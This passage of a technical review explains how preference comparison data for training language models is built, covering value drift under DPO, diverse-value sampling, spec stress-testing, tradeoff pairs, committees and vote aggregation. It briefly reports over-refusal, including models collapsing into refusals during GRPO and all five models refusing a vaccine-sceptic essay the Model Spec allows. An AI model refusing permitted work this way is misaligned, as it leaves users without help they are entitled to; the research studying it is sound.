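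To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset of paired responses that differed widely in the values they expressed. Qwen 2.5 72B wrote two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given value and the other opposing it. For example, one response on how to deal with violent criminals recommended the death penalty as a deterrent, and the other rejected it because it can't be undone. The researchers trained models with the supportive response always preferred, then repeated the training with the labels reversed.

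The table shows results for Llama 3 3B after fine-tuning on WildChat. Each number is a change in the probability of a stance. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

| Topic | Method | UltraFeedback: support / opposition | Wide value gap, support preferred: support | Wide value gap, opposition preferred: opposition |
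|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 / +0.06 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 / 0.00 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 / +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 / +0.10 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 / −0.01 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 / 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Climate action | DPO | +0.01 / +0.10 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Climate action | SimPO | +0.27 / −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
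| Climate action | PPO | +0.20 / −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

With DPO, the wide value gap made a large difference on all three topics. A general judge would probably have rated the two responses in each pair about equally, because the same model wrote both and both answered the question. If so, pairs with almost no gap in quality changed the model's stances substantially, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn little from pairs of similar quality.

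The other methods give less support. With SimPO, the wide value gap produced a clearly larger shift only on abortion, and only when support was preferred. With PPO, it produced no larger shift on any of the three topics when support was preferred, and only a slightly larger one when opposition was preferred. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a smaller penalty did allow more change. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to abortion by 0.35 in a model fine-tuned on Alpaca. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two methods. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from these settings.

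The starting point also affected DPO. Qwen 3 4B, fine-tuned on WildChat, became much more supportive of immigration when the preferred responses supported it (+0.56), but only a little more opposed when they opposed it (+0.16). A wide value gap also did not always move a model in the intended direction. When Llama 3 3B was trained with DPO on responses written to support racism, its probability of giving a supportive answer fell by 0.07.

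The two kinds of dataset differed in more than the value gap. The synthetic prompts all concerned the 11 test topics, and all the labels on a given topic favoured the same side. UltraFeedback covers a far wider range of subjects. A cleaner test would use the same prompts twice, once with their original pairs of responses and once with the synthetic ones.

As in the heading experiment, the labels always favour one side. A model trained on these pairs can learn to prefer that side, but it can't learn from them when a neutral answer would be better.

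### Values that sampled responses leave out

Standard datasets may have small value gaps because models rarely write responses that express certain values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares what people prefer with what models write, using two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and diversity.

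The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and showed each person 20 of them. For each prompt, people chose among four responses. Two leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was Llama 3.3 70B's default response. People's preferences varied widely within every country.

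The 21 language models tested varied much less than people did. In English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented responses in Hindi, so the language of a prompt can affect the values in the response.

The 41% figure leaves out every choice of Llama's default response, which people in the United States picked 61% of the time and people in India 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded those choices because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so two of the four options usually expressed the same values. But many people may have picked the default for its style or usefulness. The survey shows that people's values differ, but it doesn't show that values decide most of their choices between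 responses.

For comparison data, it matters most whether a set of candidate responses includes the values that people might prefer. Zhang and colleagues drew four responses to each prompt from each model. On average, only 15% of these sets included a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Choosing words more randomly didn't reliably help.

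If each of four independent draws has the same chance p of being traditional, the chance that at least one is traditional is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

For this to equal 15%, p must be about 4%. Reaching 60% would then take 23 draws instead of four, and people would have to read many near-duplicates to find the responses that differ.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively-correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking a model to write all four responses in a set at once and make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value.

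In one example, a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat. Four independent GPT-4o responses all began "Of course!" and asked much the same question. When GPT-4o wrote four responses together, one suggested spending five minutes on the task, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. A label on the second set could show whether the user wanted company or a push to get back to work, while a label on the first would reveal little beyond a taste in wording.

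### Learning preferences that sampling misses

To find out whether this variety helps training, Zhang and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects. They compared responses from one Llama model sampled independently, the 21 models in the original dataset, and one Llama model asked to express diverse values. As the labeller, GPT-4o always chose the response that best expressed a given value. They then tried to teach that preference to other models in four ways: ten examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO.

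The table shows how often GPT-4o rated the adapted Llama 3.1 8B as expressing the value better than the original model, so 50% means no change.

| Value | Method | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Examples in the prompt | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Traditional | Supervised fine-tuning | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
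| Traditional | DPO | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Traditional | GRPO | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |
| Survival | Examples in the prompt | 40.1% | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| Survival | Supervised fine-tuning | 46.9% | 61.4% | 73.9% |
| Survival | DPO | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Survival | GRPO | 49.2% | 65.0% | 79.6% |

None of the methods taught either value when the responses were independent samples from one model. Using responses from 21 models helped somewhat, but asking one model for responses with diverse values worked much better for all three methods that train the model. Putting examples in the prompt was less effective, and for survival values it worked worse with the diverse responses than with those from 21 models.

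Diverse responses also helped with values that the models already favoured. With DPO, the win rate for self-expression values was 67.6% when training used one model's independent samples and 95.8% when it used diverse responses. Even when plenty of responses express a value, a model can't learn to prefer it from pairs in which both responses express it equally.

DPO gives the cleanest comparison for the 8B model because its settings stayed the same across the three datasets. For GRPO, Zhang and colleagues sometimes needed a stronger penalty to stop models from collapsing into refusals. For survival values, the penalty was four times larger with independent samples than with diverse ones, which could explain part of the difference.

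The experiment was designed to show, and does show, whether each dataset allowed a model to learn the labeller's preference. Because GPT-4o chose the labels and judged the results, the experiment doesn't show that people would notice or welcome the changes. As in *Value Drifts*, the labels always favoured one end of a dimension. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend training chatbots this way.

They later used the method to collect Community Alignment, a set of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how much preferences differ on the same responses.

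### Knowing which differences matter

To choose pairs for their differences, researchers must first decide which differences to include. Zhang and colleagues began with four value dimensions from earlier research and tested them on about 200 people in each country. Participants could also write the reply they would have liked to see. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions stood out, so the researchers concentrated on those, but they acknowledge that they may have missed other dimensions.

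Even well-established dimensions may not explain the same differences in a new setting. The two dimensions account for large differences between countries in the World Values Survey, which asks about topics such as religion, abortion and national pride. People's choices of chatbot responses varied a great deal within each country, but the two dimensions didn't account for differences in those choices between countries.

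Deciding which differences to ignore is just as hard. Huang and Goyal counted tone among 21 irrelevant features, which makes sense for a question about a date or a capital city. For someone worried about coming off an antidepressant, a warm tone may be a large part of what makes a reply good. A method that removes differences in tone would remove what this user cares about, and a reward model that ignores tone would give a kind reply and a cold one similar scores.

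Developers can look in the data for the ways responses differ instead of naming them in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) does this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a numerical summary of a text into a small number of features that people can interpret. The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its labellers express. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six widely used datasets. One was whether a response had several paragraphs and used headers.

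This kind of analysis can show that a dataset mostly teaches formatting, or that labellers reward something nobody intended, but it can only find differences that the responses contain.

Asking a model for diverse values partly avoids the problem, since it increased variety along dimensions the instruction didn't mention. But the variety depends on what the model treats as diverse. Even with the new instruction, 40% of the sets had no traditional response and 47% had none that expressed survival values. Zhang and colleagues could count these gaps only because they had chosen the two dimensions beforehand. They describe their evidence for the new sampling method as weaker than their evidence against the old one, because they tested learning only along those two dimensions.

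Even when two responses differ on the right dimensions, it still matters how close the choice between them is. A label can only inform the weights of dimensions on which the responses differ, and it reveals little about those weights if the tradeoff is so lopsided that nearly every labeller would choose the same response.

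## How tradeoff cases are found and written

Ordinary sampling seldom produces good tradeoff pairs. Negatively-correlated sampling makes the responses more varied, but it doesn't select the prompts, and most prompts don't bring two merits into conflict. Developers therefore also search for prompts that do, and then write or select responses to them.

### Queries that force a choice

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that pose tradeoffs on a large scale in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*. They wanted to find weak points in specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. The same search can be the first step in making comparison data.

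They started from 3,307 values that earlier research had extracted from real conversations with Claude. These make nearly 5.5 million possible pairs of values, of which they sampled 150,000. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Give a language model two values and ask it to imagine a user's question that an assistant could answer only by trading one against the other. Keep the question and discard the rest.
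2. Ask for two rewrites of the question, one leaning heavily towards each value. Each pair of values now has three queries.
3. Send every query to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
4. Have a model write a scale of seven answering strategies for each value, from 0 (strongly opposing it) to 6 (strongly favouring it). Each scale varies one value and holds the other fixed.
5. Have a judge model match each answer to a strategy on both scales.
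6. Keep the queries on which the twelve scores have a standard deviation of at least 1.5.
7. Remove near-duplicates, giving priority to queries with more disagreement.

The cut-off in step 6 keeps only queries that clearly split the models. A query passes if six models score 2 and six score 5, which gives a standard deviation of exactly 1.5. It is dropped if eleven models score 3 and one scores 6, because the standard deviation is then only 0.83.

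Step 7 uses a method called k-center selection. A model first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that similar queries lie close together. Starting from one query, the program repeatedly adds the query with the largest value of

disagreement × distance to the nearest query already selected

and stops when no remaining query reaches 0.8. A query with a disagreement of 2 therefore has to be 0.4 away from its nearest selected neighbour, and one with a disagreement of 1.5 has to be about 0.53 away. Queries 0.4 apart can still be very alike. In one example, a parent considers running a renewable energy start-up, and in the other a parent considers co-founding a start-up. Both face 70–80 hour weeks, and both have a child who wants a soccer coach. The number of queries is therefore larger than the number of distinct tradeoffs.

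### What divided answers reveal

The search produced more than 300,000 queries. At least two models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 of them. The split was much wider on over 70,000, with some models favouring a value and others opposing it. One query was about whether an internet company should charge less in poor rural areas than in rich cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower rural prices, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

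Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, using three judge models that agreed with one another only moderately. All five models broke the specification on 1.1% of randomly chosen queries and 5.1% of high-disagreement queries. In their summary, the researchers describe the increase as 5 to 13 times.

When five models try different strategies and all fail, the specification may leave no way to succeed. For example, some queries ask for risky information that has legitimate research uses. Answering breaks the safety rules, and refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions. Labels on such a query would reflect each labeller's own priorities, so it makes sense to fix the specification before paying for labels.

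On roughly 95% of high-disagreement queries, though, at least one of the five models was not judged to have failed. Sometimes all five complied with the specification and still answered very differently. For example, when asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. Queries like this seem better suited to comparison data, because the specification allows both answers and a label would add a preference between them that the specification doesn't give.

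Searching for disagreement between models also misses some conflicts. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec models should also present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Because all five responded the same way, a filter that looks for split scores would discard the query. Disagreement can also come from differences in pretraining and alignment methods rather than from the specification, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

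### Contrived cases and biased generators

A model asked to combine two randomly chosen values will nearly always produce a question, even if no user would ever ask it. The rewrites in step 2 make the questions even less realistic by pushing each one to an extreme. The choice of generator and judge also affects the results. The 3,307 values came from conversations with Claude, so they lean towards those Claude expresses, and Claude models did most of the judging. Safety measures blocked many requests to generate dangerous scenarios, so real biological and chemical risks are underrepresented.

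Researchers can also draw pairs from a psychological theory or a model specification instead of pairing at random. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle with opposed values facing each other. Pairing values across the circle gives 12 pairs, such as power against universalism. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits Anthropic's specification into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197. Anthropic's 205 statements would make 20,910 pairs, few enough for a model to check each one for a conflict.

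Other researchers work on realism directly. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for categories of query that lead models to break a specification and are general enough to turn up in real use. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, OpenAI, 2026) describes 596 test prompts written with the help of models, each reviewed for realism by at least one researcher. These are simple everyday requests, so they are less contrived but probably contain fewer hard conflicts. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Models have changed enough since 2025 that a developer reusing the stress-test queries should collect new answers first.

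Forcing a choice can also make it look as if there is a preference when there is none. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when choosing between two values in the abstract. The models took one of these options between 48% and 100% of the time. The study tested language models, but the same risk exists with human labellers. If many labellers would choose "depends", the query is probably missing the fact that would decide it, and its writer should add that fact.

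### From a query to a pair

A query still needs two responses, and it is safer to write a pair that differs only in how it handles the tradeoff. Taking two of the twelve models' answers from opposite ends of a scale, such as those of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 on pricing, is quicker, but those answers also differ in length, layout and manner. A model trained on them could learn those differences instead of the tradeoff, much as Huang and Goyal's models picked up Gemma's emojis.

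One of the stress-test queries asks for a paragraph that promises a company's board savings of 50%, without caveats. Suppose the savings would come from a new scheduling system, and the user has said the figure came from the supplier. The writer should first state the tradeoff in a sentence: either the user gets the confident paragraph they asked for, or the board learns what the figure is based on. The writer should then write, for each side, a response that a sensible person could defend.

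| Response A | Response B |
|---|---|
| "We are confident that the new scheduling system will cut our operating costs by 50%. It replaces three separate tools with one, so staff will enter each shift only once. We ask the board to approve it today." | "The supplier estimates that the new scheduling system will cut our operating costs by 50%. It replaces three separate tools with one, so staff will enter each shift only once. We ask the board to approve it today." |

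These responses have the same number of words and differ only in their first three words. Response A follows the instruction and leaves the user responsible for the figure. Response B is nearly as persuasive and lets the board judge the source, but the user may see the attribution as the kind of caveat they ruled out.

Both responses have to be good-faith attempts to help the user. If Response B refused the request and lectured the user about honesty, or if Response A invented a study to support the 50%, labellers would reject that response for reasons unrelated to the tradeoff. Writers can check for this by asking someone who doesn't know the intended tradeoff to list every difference between the two responses, then editing out the unintended ones. Next, they test the pair on a small group of labellers. If ten out of ten choose Response B, the pair is too lopsided to be useful.

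Closely matched pairs raise the risk of likelihood displacement, so developers could check them with Razin and colleagues' similarity score before using them for DPO.

### Revising one response

Writing matched pairs by hand is slow, but a language model can do much of the writing. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) take an answer from the model they want to train and ask a stronger model to improve it with as few changes as possible. They tell the stronger model to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needs no correction. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. They discard revisions that change the length too much, because this usually means the stronger model misunderstood the task. They obtained 29,000 pairs from 32,000 prompts.

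They compared these pairs with three other kinds by training Llama 3 8B on each. The table shows the vocabulary overlap between the two responses and the largest gain, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard at any of 18 checkpoints. MixEval-Hard is a benchmark of questions with known answers. APO-zero is a variant of DPO that explicitly raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one.

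| How the pairs were made | Overlap | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model revises Llama's answer | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| A judge picks the better of two answers by Llama | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| A judge picks the better of two answers by other models | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| A stronger model writes a new answer, which always wins | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The first and last rows use the same stronger model for the preferred responses. Revising Llama's answer helped and replacing it did harm, so that model's strength can't explain the gain. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that unrelated differences between the responses mislead training. But with ordinary DPO, the revised pairs did worse than pairs of Llama's own answers, and on a later version of the benchmark the two kinds of pairs were about equal (+5.05 and +5.20). So revision's advantage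 depends on a loss that controls how each response's probability changes. The revisions were also far from minimal, since their 43% overlap with the original answers was only slightly more than the overlap between two separate answers by Llama.

A revision that makes an answer clearer, more correct and more engaging produces a one-sided pair. A tradeoff pair requires an instruction to improve one merit at the expense of another. For Response A from the board example, the instruction could be to attribute the 50% figure to its source, keep the length the same and change nothing else. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't test instructions like this. The reviser may still make other changes, and its habits of style may appear in every revised response. Starting half the revisions from the cautious reply and half from the confident one would stop those habits from always appearing on the same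 side.

### Asking a committee

Developers who already have a large pool of responses can search it for pairs on which several reward models disagree. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of robot clips this way. The idea goes back to *Query by Committee* (1992), in which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky trained a committee of learners on the same examples and then chose the question the learners disagreed on most as the next one to ask.

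One of Seung and colleagues' two test problems was a guessing game in which the learner must find a hidden threshold on a line. Each committee member is a guess at the threshold that fits the answers so far, so a question that divides a large committee evenly cuts the remaining range roughly in half. Ten such questions reduce the range to about a thousandth of its original size, while ten randomly placed questions leave about a sixth of it on average. In general, they found that error fell exponentially with the number of questions chosen by committee, but much more slowly with random questions.

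*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) measures a committee's disagreement over a comparison pair as p(1 − p), where p is the share of members that prefer the first response. With ten members, a 5–5 split scores 0.25 and a 9–1 split scores 0.09. The same formula measures a labeller's uncertainty, but disagreement differs from uncertainty because a committee can split evenly while every member is sure of its answer.

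*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses both kinds of uncertainty. The model being trained writes 20 responses to each prompt, and every committee member votes for its favourite. Prompts with widely scattered votes go to the labeller. The first response in the pair is the favourite of a randomly chosen member, and the second is the response whose gap from the first causes the most disagreement among members. The committee supplies the label for the other prompts.

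AERO also discards pairs that the members themselves find too close to call. It averages the entropy of their predictions, which can't exceed 0.69, and rejects any pair above 0.6. For a single prediction, that means any probability between 29% and 71%. Here is how the two measures treat three pairs:

| Ten members' estimates of the chance that A is preferred | Disagreement, p(1 − p) | Average entropy | Passes AERO's filter? |
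|---|---|---|---|
| Five say 95%, five say 5% | 0.25 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Five say 55%, five say 45% | 0.25 | 0.69 | No |
| All say 95% | 0 | 0.20 | Yes |

The first pair is an open question that a label could help settle. The second might be a near-duplicate, which is safe to discard, but it might also be a well-balanced tradeoff, and the filter would discard both. Anyone using a committee to find tradeoff pairs should drop this filter, or apply it only after removing near-duplicates by another method.

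In tests on models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, AERO had higher win rates than three other methods given the same number of labels. However, a reward model supplied those labels, so the tests didn't involve people with conflicting priorities. Committees, like the stress-test filter, can also miss cases because members trained on the same data may agree and all be wrong. Still, a committee is more informative than the score gap from one reward model, since *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models score pairs that divide annotators much like pairs on which annotators agree.

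### Edge cases for a person to judge

A committee can only choose among responses that already exist. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote new cases during a conversation. It received a description of the subject and the person's answers so far, with instructions to write an informative case that was easy to judge. In one session, it asked whether it would be ethical to steal bread from a large corporation to feed your family if you couldn't find work. The participant had no problem with that, but added that a different motive, getting back at the corporation, would make the theft wrong.

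The study's 388 participants each spent five minutes on one of three subjects: when stealing bread is acceptable, which articles they would read, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases. Methods in which the model asked the questions beat participants' own written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when speed also counted. These methods included general questions as well as edge cases, and yes-or-no questions were the most consistent. For email addresses, edge cases were the only method that clearly improved on asking nothing.

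The email task also showed why concrete cases help, since people may not notice where their boundary lies until they see a case near it. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

Li and colleagues warn that letting a model write the questions could lead people to defer to it, although they found no sign that talking to the model had changed participants' later judgements. They also tried replacing people with simulated personas, which worked for articles and email addresses but not for the moral questions. So a model may be able to write cases about conflicts of values, but we shouldn't assume it can judge them.

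Human writers have biases of their own. *EDGEGEN* (2026) compares ten scenarios people chose for training a customer-service agent with ten written by a model. The human scenarios were mostly requests that the agent should approve, and none required it to verify a claim. Half of the model's scenarios were requests that the agent should deny or check first, such as one from a customer claiming that a flight had already left. Ten scenarios of each kind is a tiny sample, but the gap is easy to understand, since people tend to think first of requests that go smoothly.

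### Two responses or two prompts

A response pair keeps the prompt fixed and varies the answer. A prompt pair consists of two similar prompts that differ in which answer is better. Developers can combine them by offering the same two responses after both prompts.

In the board example, suppose one prompt mentions that the supplier has signed a contract guaranteeing the 50% saving, and the other mentions that the figure comes from a single customer. A labeller might choose the confident Response A in the first case and the attributed Response B in the second. Write the gap between A's score and B's as

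gap = a + b × g

where g is 1 if the contract guarantees the saving and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing A with the guarantee suggests that a + b is positive, and choosing B without it suggests that a is negative. Together they imply that b is positive, so the guarantee changes the preference. Either label alone could come from a general taste for confident or careful prose, but no fixed taste explains both. Real labels are noisy, so each prompt would need several.

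The three versions of each stress-test query form a rough series of this kind, but the generator could rewrite the whole question, so several facts may change at once. Software engineers control the changes more closely by placing tests on and near the edges of a program's rules. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, a tester tries day 30 and day 31. *AdaT2* (2026) applies this approach to conversational agents, and paired prompts can be used to train these agents as well as test them. In an earlier method, one test target could contain several boundaries, so the generator had to infer which one to test and what the right behaviour was. AdaT2 instead uses statements that each give one condition and the behaviour expected when it holds.

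That works well for a returns policy, where the condition is already written down. For a conflict between candour and persuasion, someone first has to find out which facts should change the answer. The participant who excused stealing for a hungry family but not for revenge volunteered one such fact, the thief's motive. Two prompts that differ only in that motive would test whether other people make the same distinction.

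## Whether labels on close cases can be trusted

The main objection to hard pairs is that their labels are unreliable. The closer two responses are in quality, the less a labeler's choice between them means. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this with AI safety researchers, who scored research proposals from 1 to 5. When a confident researcher scored two proposals at least one point apart, other researchers agreed about which was better 68% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% when the gap was at least two points. The 68% includes those wider gaps, so agreement on pairs between one and two points apart must have been only about 60%.

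So the objection holds for single labels. Whether it is a reason to avoid hard pairs depends on why people disagree and how developers handle the disagreement.

### Why labellers disagree

Suppose ten people compare two replies about sertraline, and five choose the fuller explanation while five choose the more cautious reply. Some may have misread a reply or pressed the wrong key. Some may have taken "better" to mean more useful to this user, and others safer for anyone who might ask. Still others may understand the task and both replies, but care more about informing people or more about protecting them. Extra labels will average out the mistakes and clearer instructions will settle what "better" means, but only the difference in values bears on where the boundary should lie.

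Asking the same person twice helps to separate these causes. Let p be the chance that a particular labeller picks Response A, which may vary from person to person. Two labels from that labeller agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging this over everyone, and subtracting the rate at which two different people agree, gives

same-person agreement − different-person agreement = 2 × variance of p

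If everyone has the same p, the variance is zero, and labellers contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. If people have settled but opposite preferences, they contradict themselves far less often than they contradict each other. The table shows what a developer would see in three cases that each produce a 50–50 split, assuming people with a settled view depart from it one time in 20.

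| Cause of the split | Same person, asked twice | Two different people | After clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random | 50% agree | 50% agree | No change |
| Two readings of the instructions | 90% agree | 50% agree | Different people agree more |
| Two sets of values | 90% agree | 50% agree | Little change |

People may pick at random on close pairs because they are careless or because they are indifferent. Repeating some pairs where one option is clearly better helps tell the two apart, since a careless labeller will be inconsistent on those too. The repeats should come some days apart and among other pairs, so that labellers don't simply remember what they chose.

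Having labellers judge the same pair again can't show whether they disagree because the instructions are vague or because their values differ, since someone who reads "better" as "safer" this week will probably read it that way next week. To tell these causes apart, the developer has to rewrite the instructions and collect new labels. Separate ratings for each quality can also help. If labellers agree that reply A explains more and reply B is more cautious, but split on which is better overall, they probably weigh the two qualities differently. If they can't agree on which reply explains more, somebody has misread a reply or the instructions define "explains" badly.

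People with the same values can also disagree about facts. Two labellers may both want to inform the user without putting them at risk, but choose differently because they disagree about how likely someone is to stop taking the drug abruptly after reading the fuller reply. Baig and colleagues recorded researchers discussing their scores and found many disagreements of this sort. They had a model sort 129 disagreements by main cause.

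| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far a proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
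| Other | 19% |

Only about a fifth of the disagreements were over how to weigh one merit against another. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, and more careful reading, editing or background material could have prevented many of those. These shares are rough, and people may disagree about chatbot replies for other reasons, but the figures are a good reason not to treat every split vote as evidence about values.

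### How many votes a close case needs

Asking more people and taking the majority vote corrects slips well in clear cases but very badly in close ones. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the votes are independent.

| Share of people who would choose A | Chance that three votes find the majority | Votes for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 3 |
| 80% | 90% | 7 |
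| 70% | 78% | 15 |
| 60% | 65% | about 65 |
| 55% | 57% | about 270 |
| 51% | 51% | about 6,800 |

For the closer cases, the number of votes needed is roughly 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)², where p is now the share of people who would choose A. Halving the distance from 50% therefore roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. With three votes, which is typical, the majority picks the more popular option in a 55–45 pair only about 57% of the time.

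Real votes may also share errors, for example when the same ambiguous sentence misleads everyone. If the correlation between votes is ρ, then n votes give about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, 100 votes are equivalent to about five independent ones. Even 270 independent votes only indicate what the majority prefers among the kind of people who voted.

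A developer seldom needs to know which side of 50% a pair falls on. Suppose 14 out of 25 people choose Response A. That share, 56%, has a standard error of about 10 points, so the true majority could easily favour B. The result still shows that the case is close, which is what anyone looking for a preference boundary needs to know. Recording only "A wins" loses that information and makes the pair look the same as one that A won by 25 votes to none. It is better to store close cases as proportions, along with the number of votes.

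Most pairs don't need 25 votes either. In the earlier example, the labeller gave equal weight to explanation and caution, so each response in the balanced tradeoff pair was equally likely to be chosen. Even so, 100 labels were enough to estimate the difference between the two weights with a standard error of 0.1. Those labels could have come from 100 different pairs with the same leads. Including tradeoffs between other merits would provide information about more weights, but with fewer labels for each.

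A single vote on a close case is weak evidence of which reply is better, but it can still be good training data. Repeated votes are worth collecting for a sample of pairs, to measure how much people differ, and for any pair that will later serve as a test question. Collecting more votes does not protect against a bias that runs through all the labels, such as a habit of choosing the longer reply.

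### From the label to the loss

Proportions only help if training uses them. The usual loss, −log σ(gap), always falls as the preferred response's score moves further ahead, so repeated training on a forced winner keeps widening the gap however narrow the vote was. A soft target replaces the winner with q, the share of people who chose A:

loss = −q log σ(gap) − (1 − q) log σ(−gap)

Here the gap is the score that the model being trained gives A minus the score it gives B. The push on the gap is q − σ(gap), which reaches zero when the model's predicted chance of choosing A equals q, the share of voters who chose A. Developers can get the same result by keeping every vote as a separate example. With 14 votes for A and 11 for B, q is 0.56, and the losses on the 25 examples add up to 25 times the loss above.

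DPO can use the same formula with the policy's own scores. If β is 0.1 and q is 0.55, training stops favoring the preferred response once the ratio of its probability to the rejected one's is about seven times what it was under the reference model. If the label forces a winner, training keeps pushing that ratio up, though the push weakens as the ratio grows.

Some datasets record how strongly each labeller preferred the winner. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested two ways to use this information. Their labellers called the winner slightly better, better or much better, which corresponds to a strength, m, of 1, 2 or 3. One method, which Meta introduced with its Llama 2 models in 2023, subtracts the strength from the gap as a margin:

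loss = −log σ(gap − m)

Wang and colleagues proposed using the strength as a weight instead:

loss = −m log σ(gap)

The next table compares how hard each kind of label pushes when the model scores both responses equally, and where the push ends.

| Label | Push at a gap of 0 | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|
| Forced winner | 0.50 | Never stops |
| Soft target, 55% chose A | 0.05 | 0.2 |
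| Soft target, 90% chose A | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Margin, "slightly better" | 0.73 | Never stops |
| Margin, "much better" | 0.95 | Never stops |
| Weight, "slightly better" | 0.50 | Never stops |
| Weight, "much better" | 1.50 | Never stops |

For a 55–45 case, training on a forced winner pushes the model ten times as hard as training on the soft target. Adding a margin to the loss makes this worse, because it strengthens the push even when the labeller saw only a slight difference.

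Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B with all three losses. On RewardBench, the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the weighted loss scored 92.7. When they started from a model that could already predict helpfulness ratings, the ordinary loss scored 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the weighted loss 93.7. The weighted loss gives a "much better" pair three times the influence of a "slightly better" one, so its lead of about a point in both cases mildly supports favouring clear differences. But RewardBench only measures how often a reward model ranks the right response first, not whether the model gives similar scores to responses that are close in quality.

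The strength of a preference is also different from the proportion of people who hold it. Everyone might find A slightly better, or half might find A much better while the other half find B much better. The Bradley-Terry model represents both strength and agreement with one number, the gap between the two responses' scores. If everyone slightly prefers A, a soft target based on the share of votes produces a very large gap. To keep strength and agreement separate, a developer needs to store both the strength ratings and the votes.

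### Asking for more than a winner

Wang and colleagues' dataset also shows how much work richer labels take and how easily cleaning removes close cases. A vendor sent each pair to three to five people. Each person first gave at least ten ratings, scoring both responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better one and indicated how strongly they preferred it.

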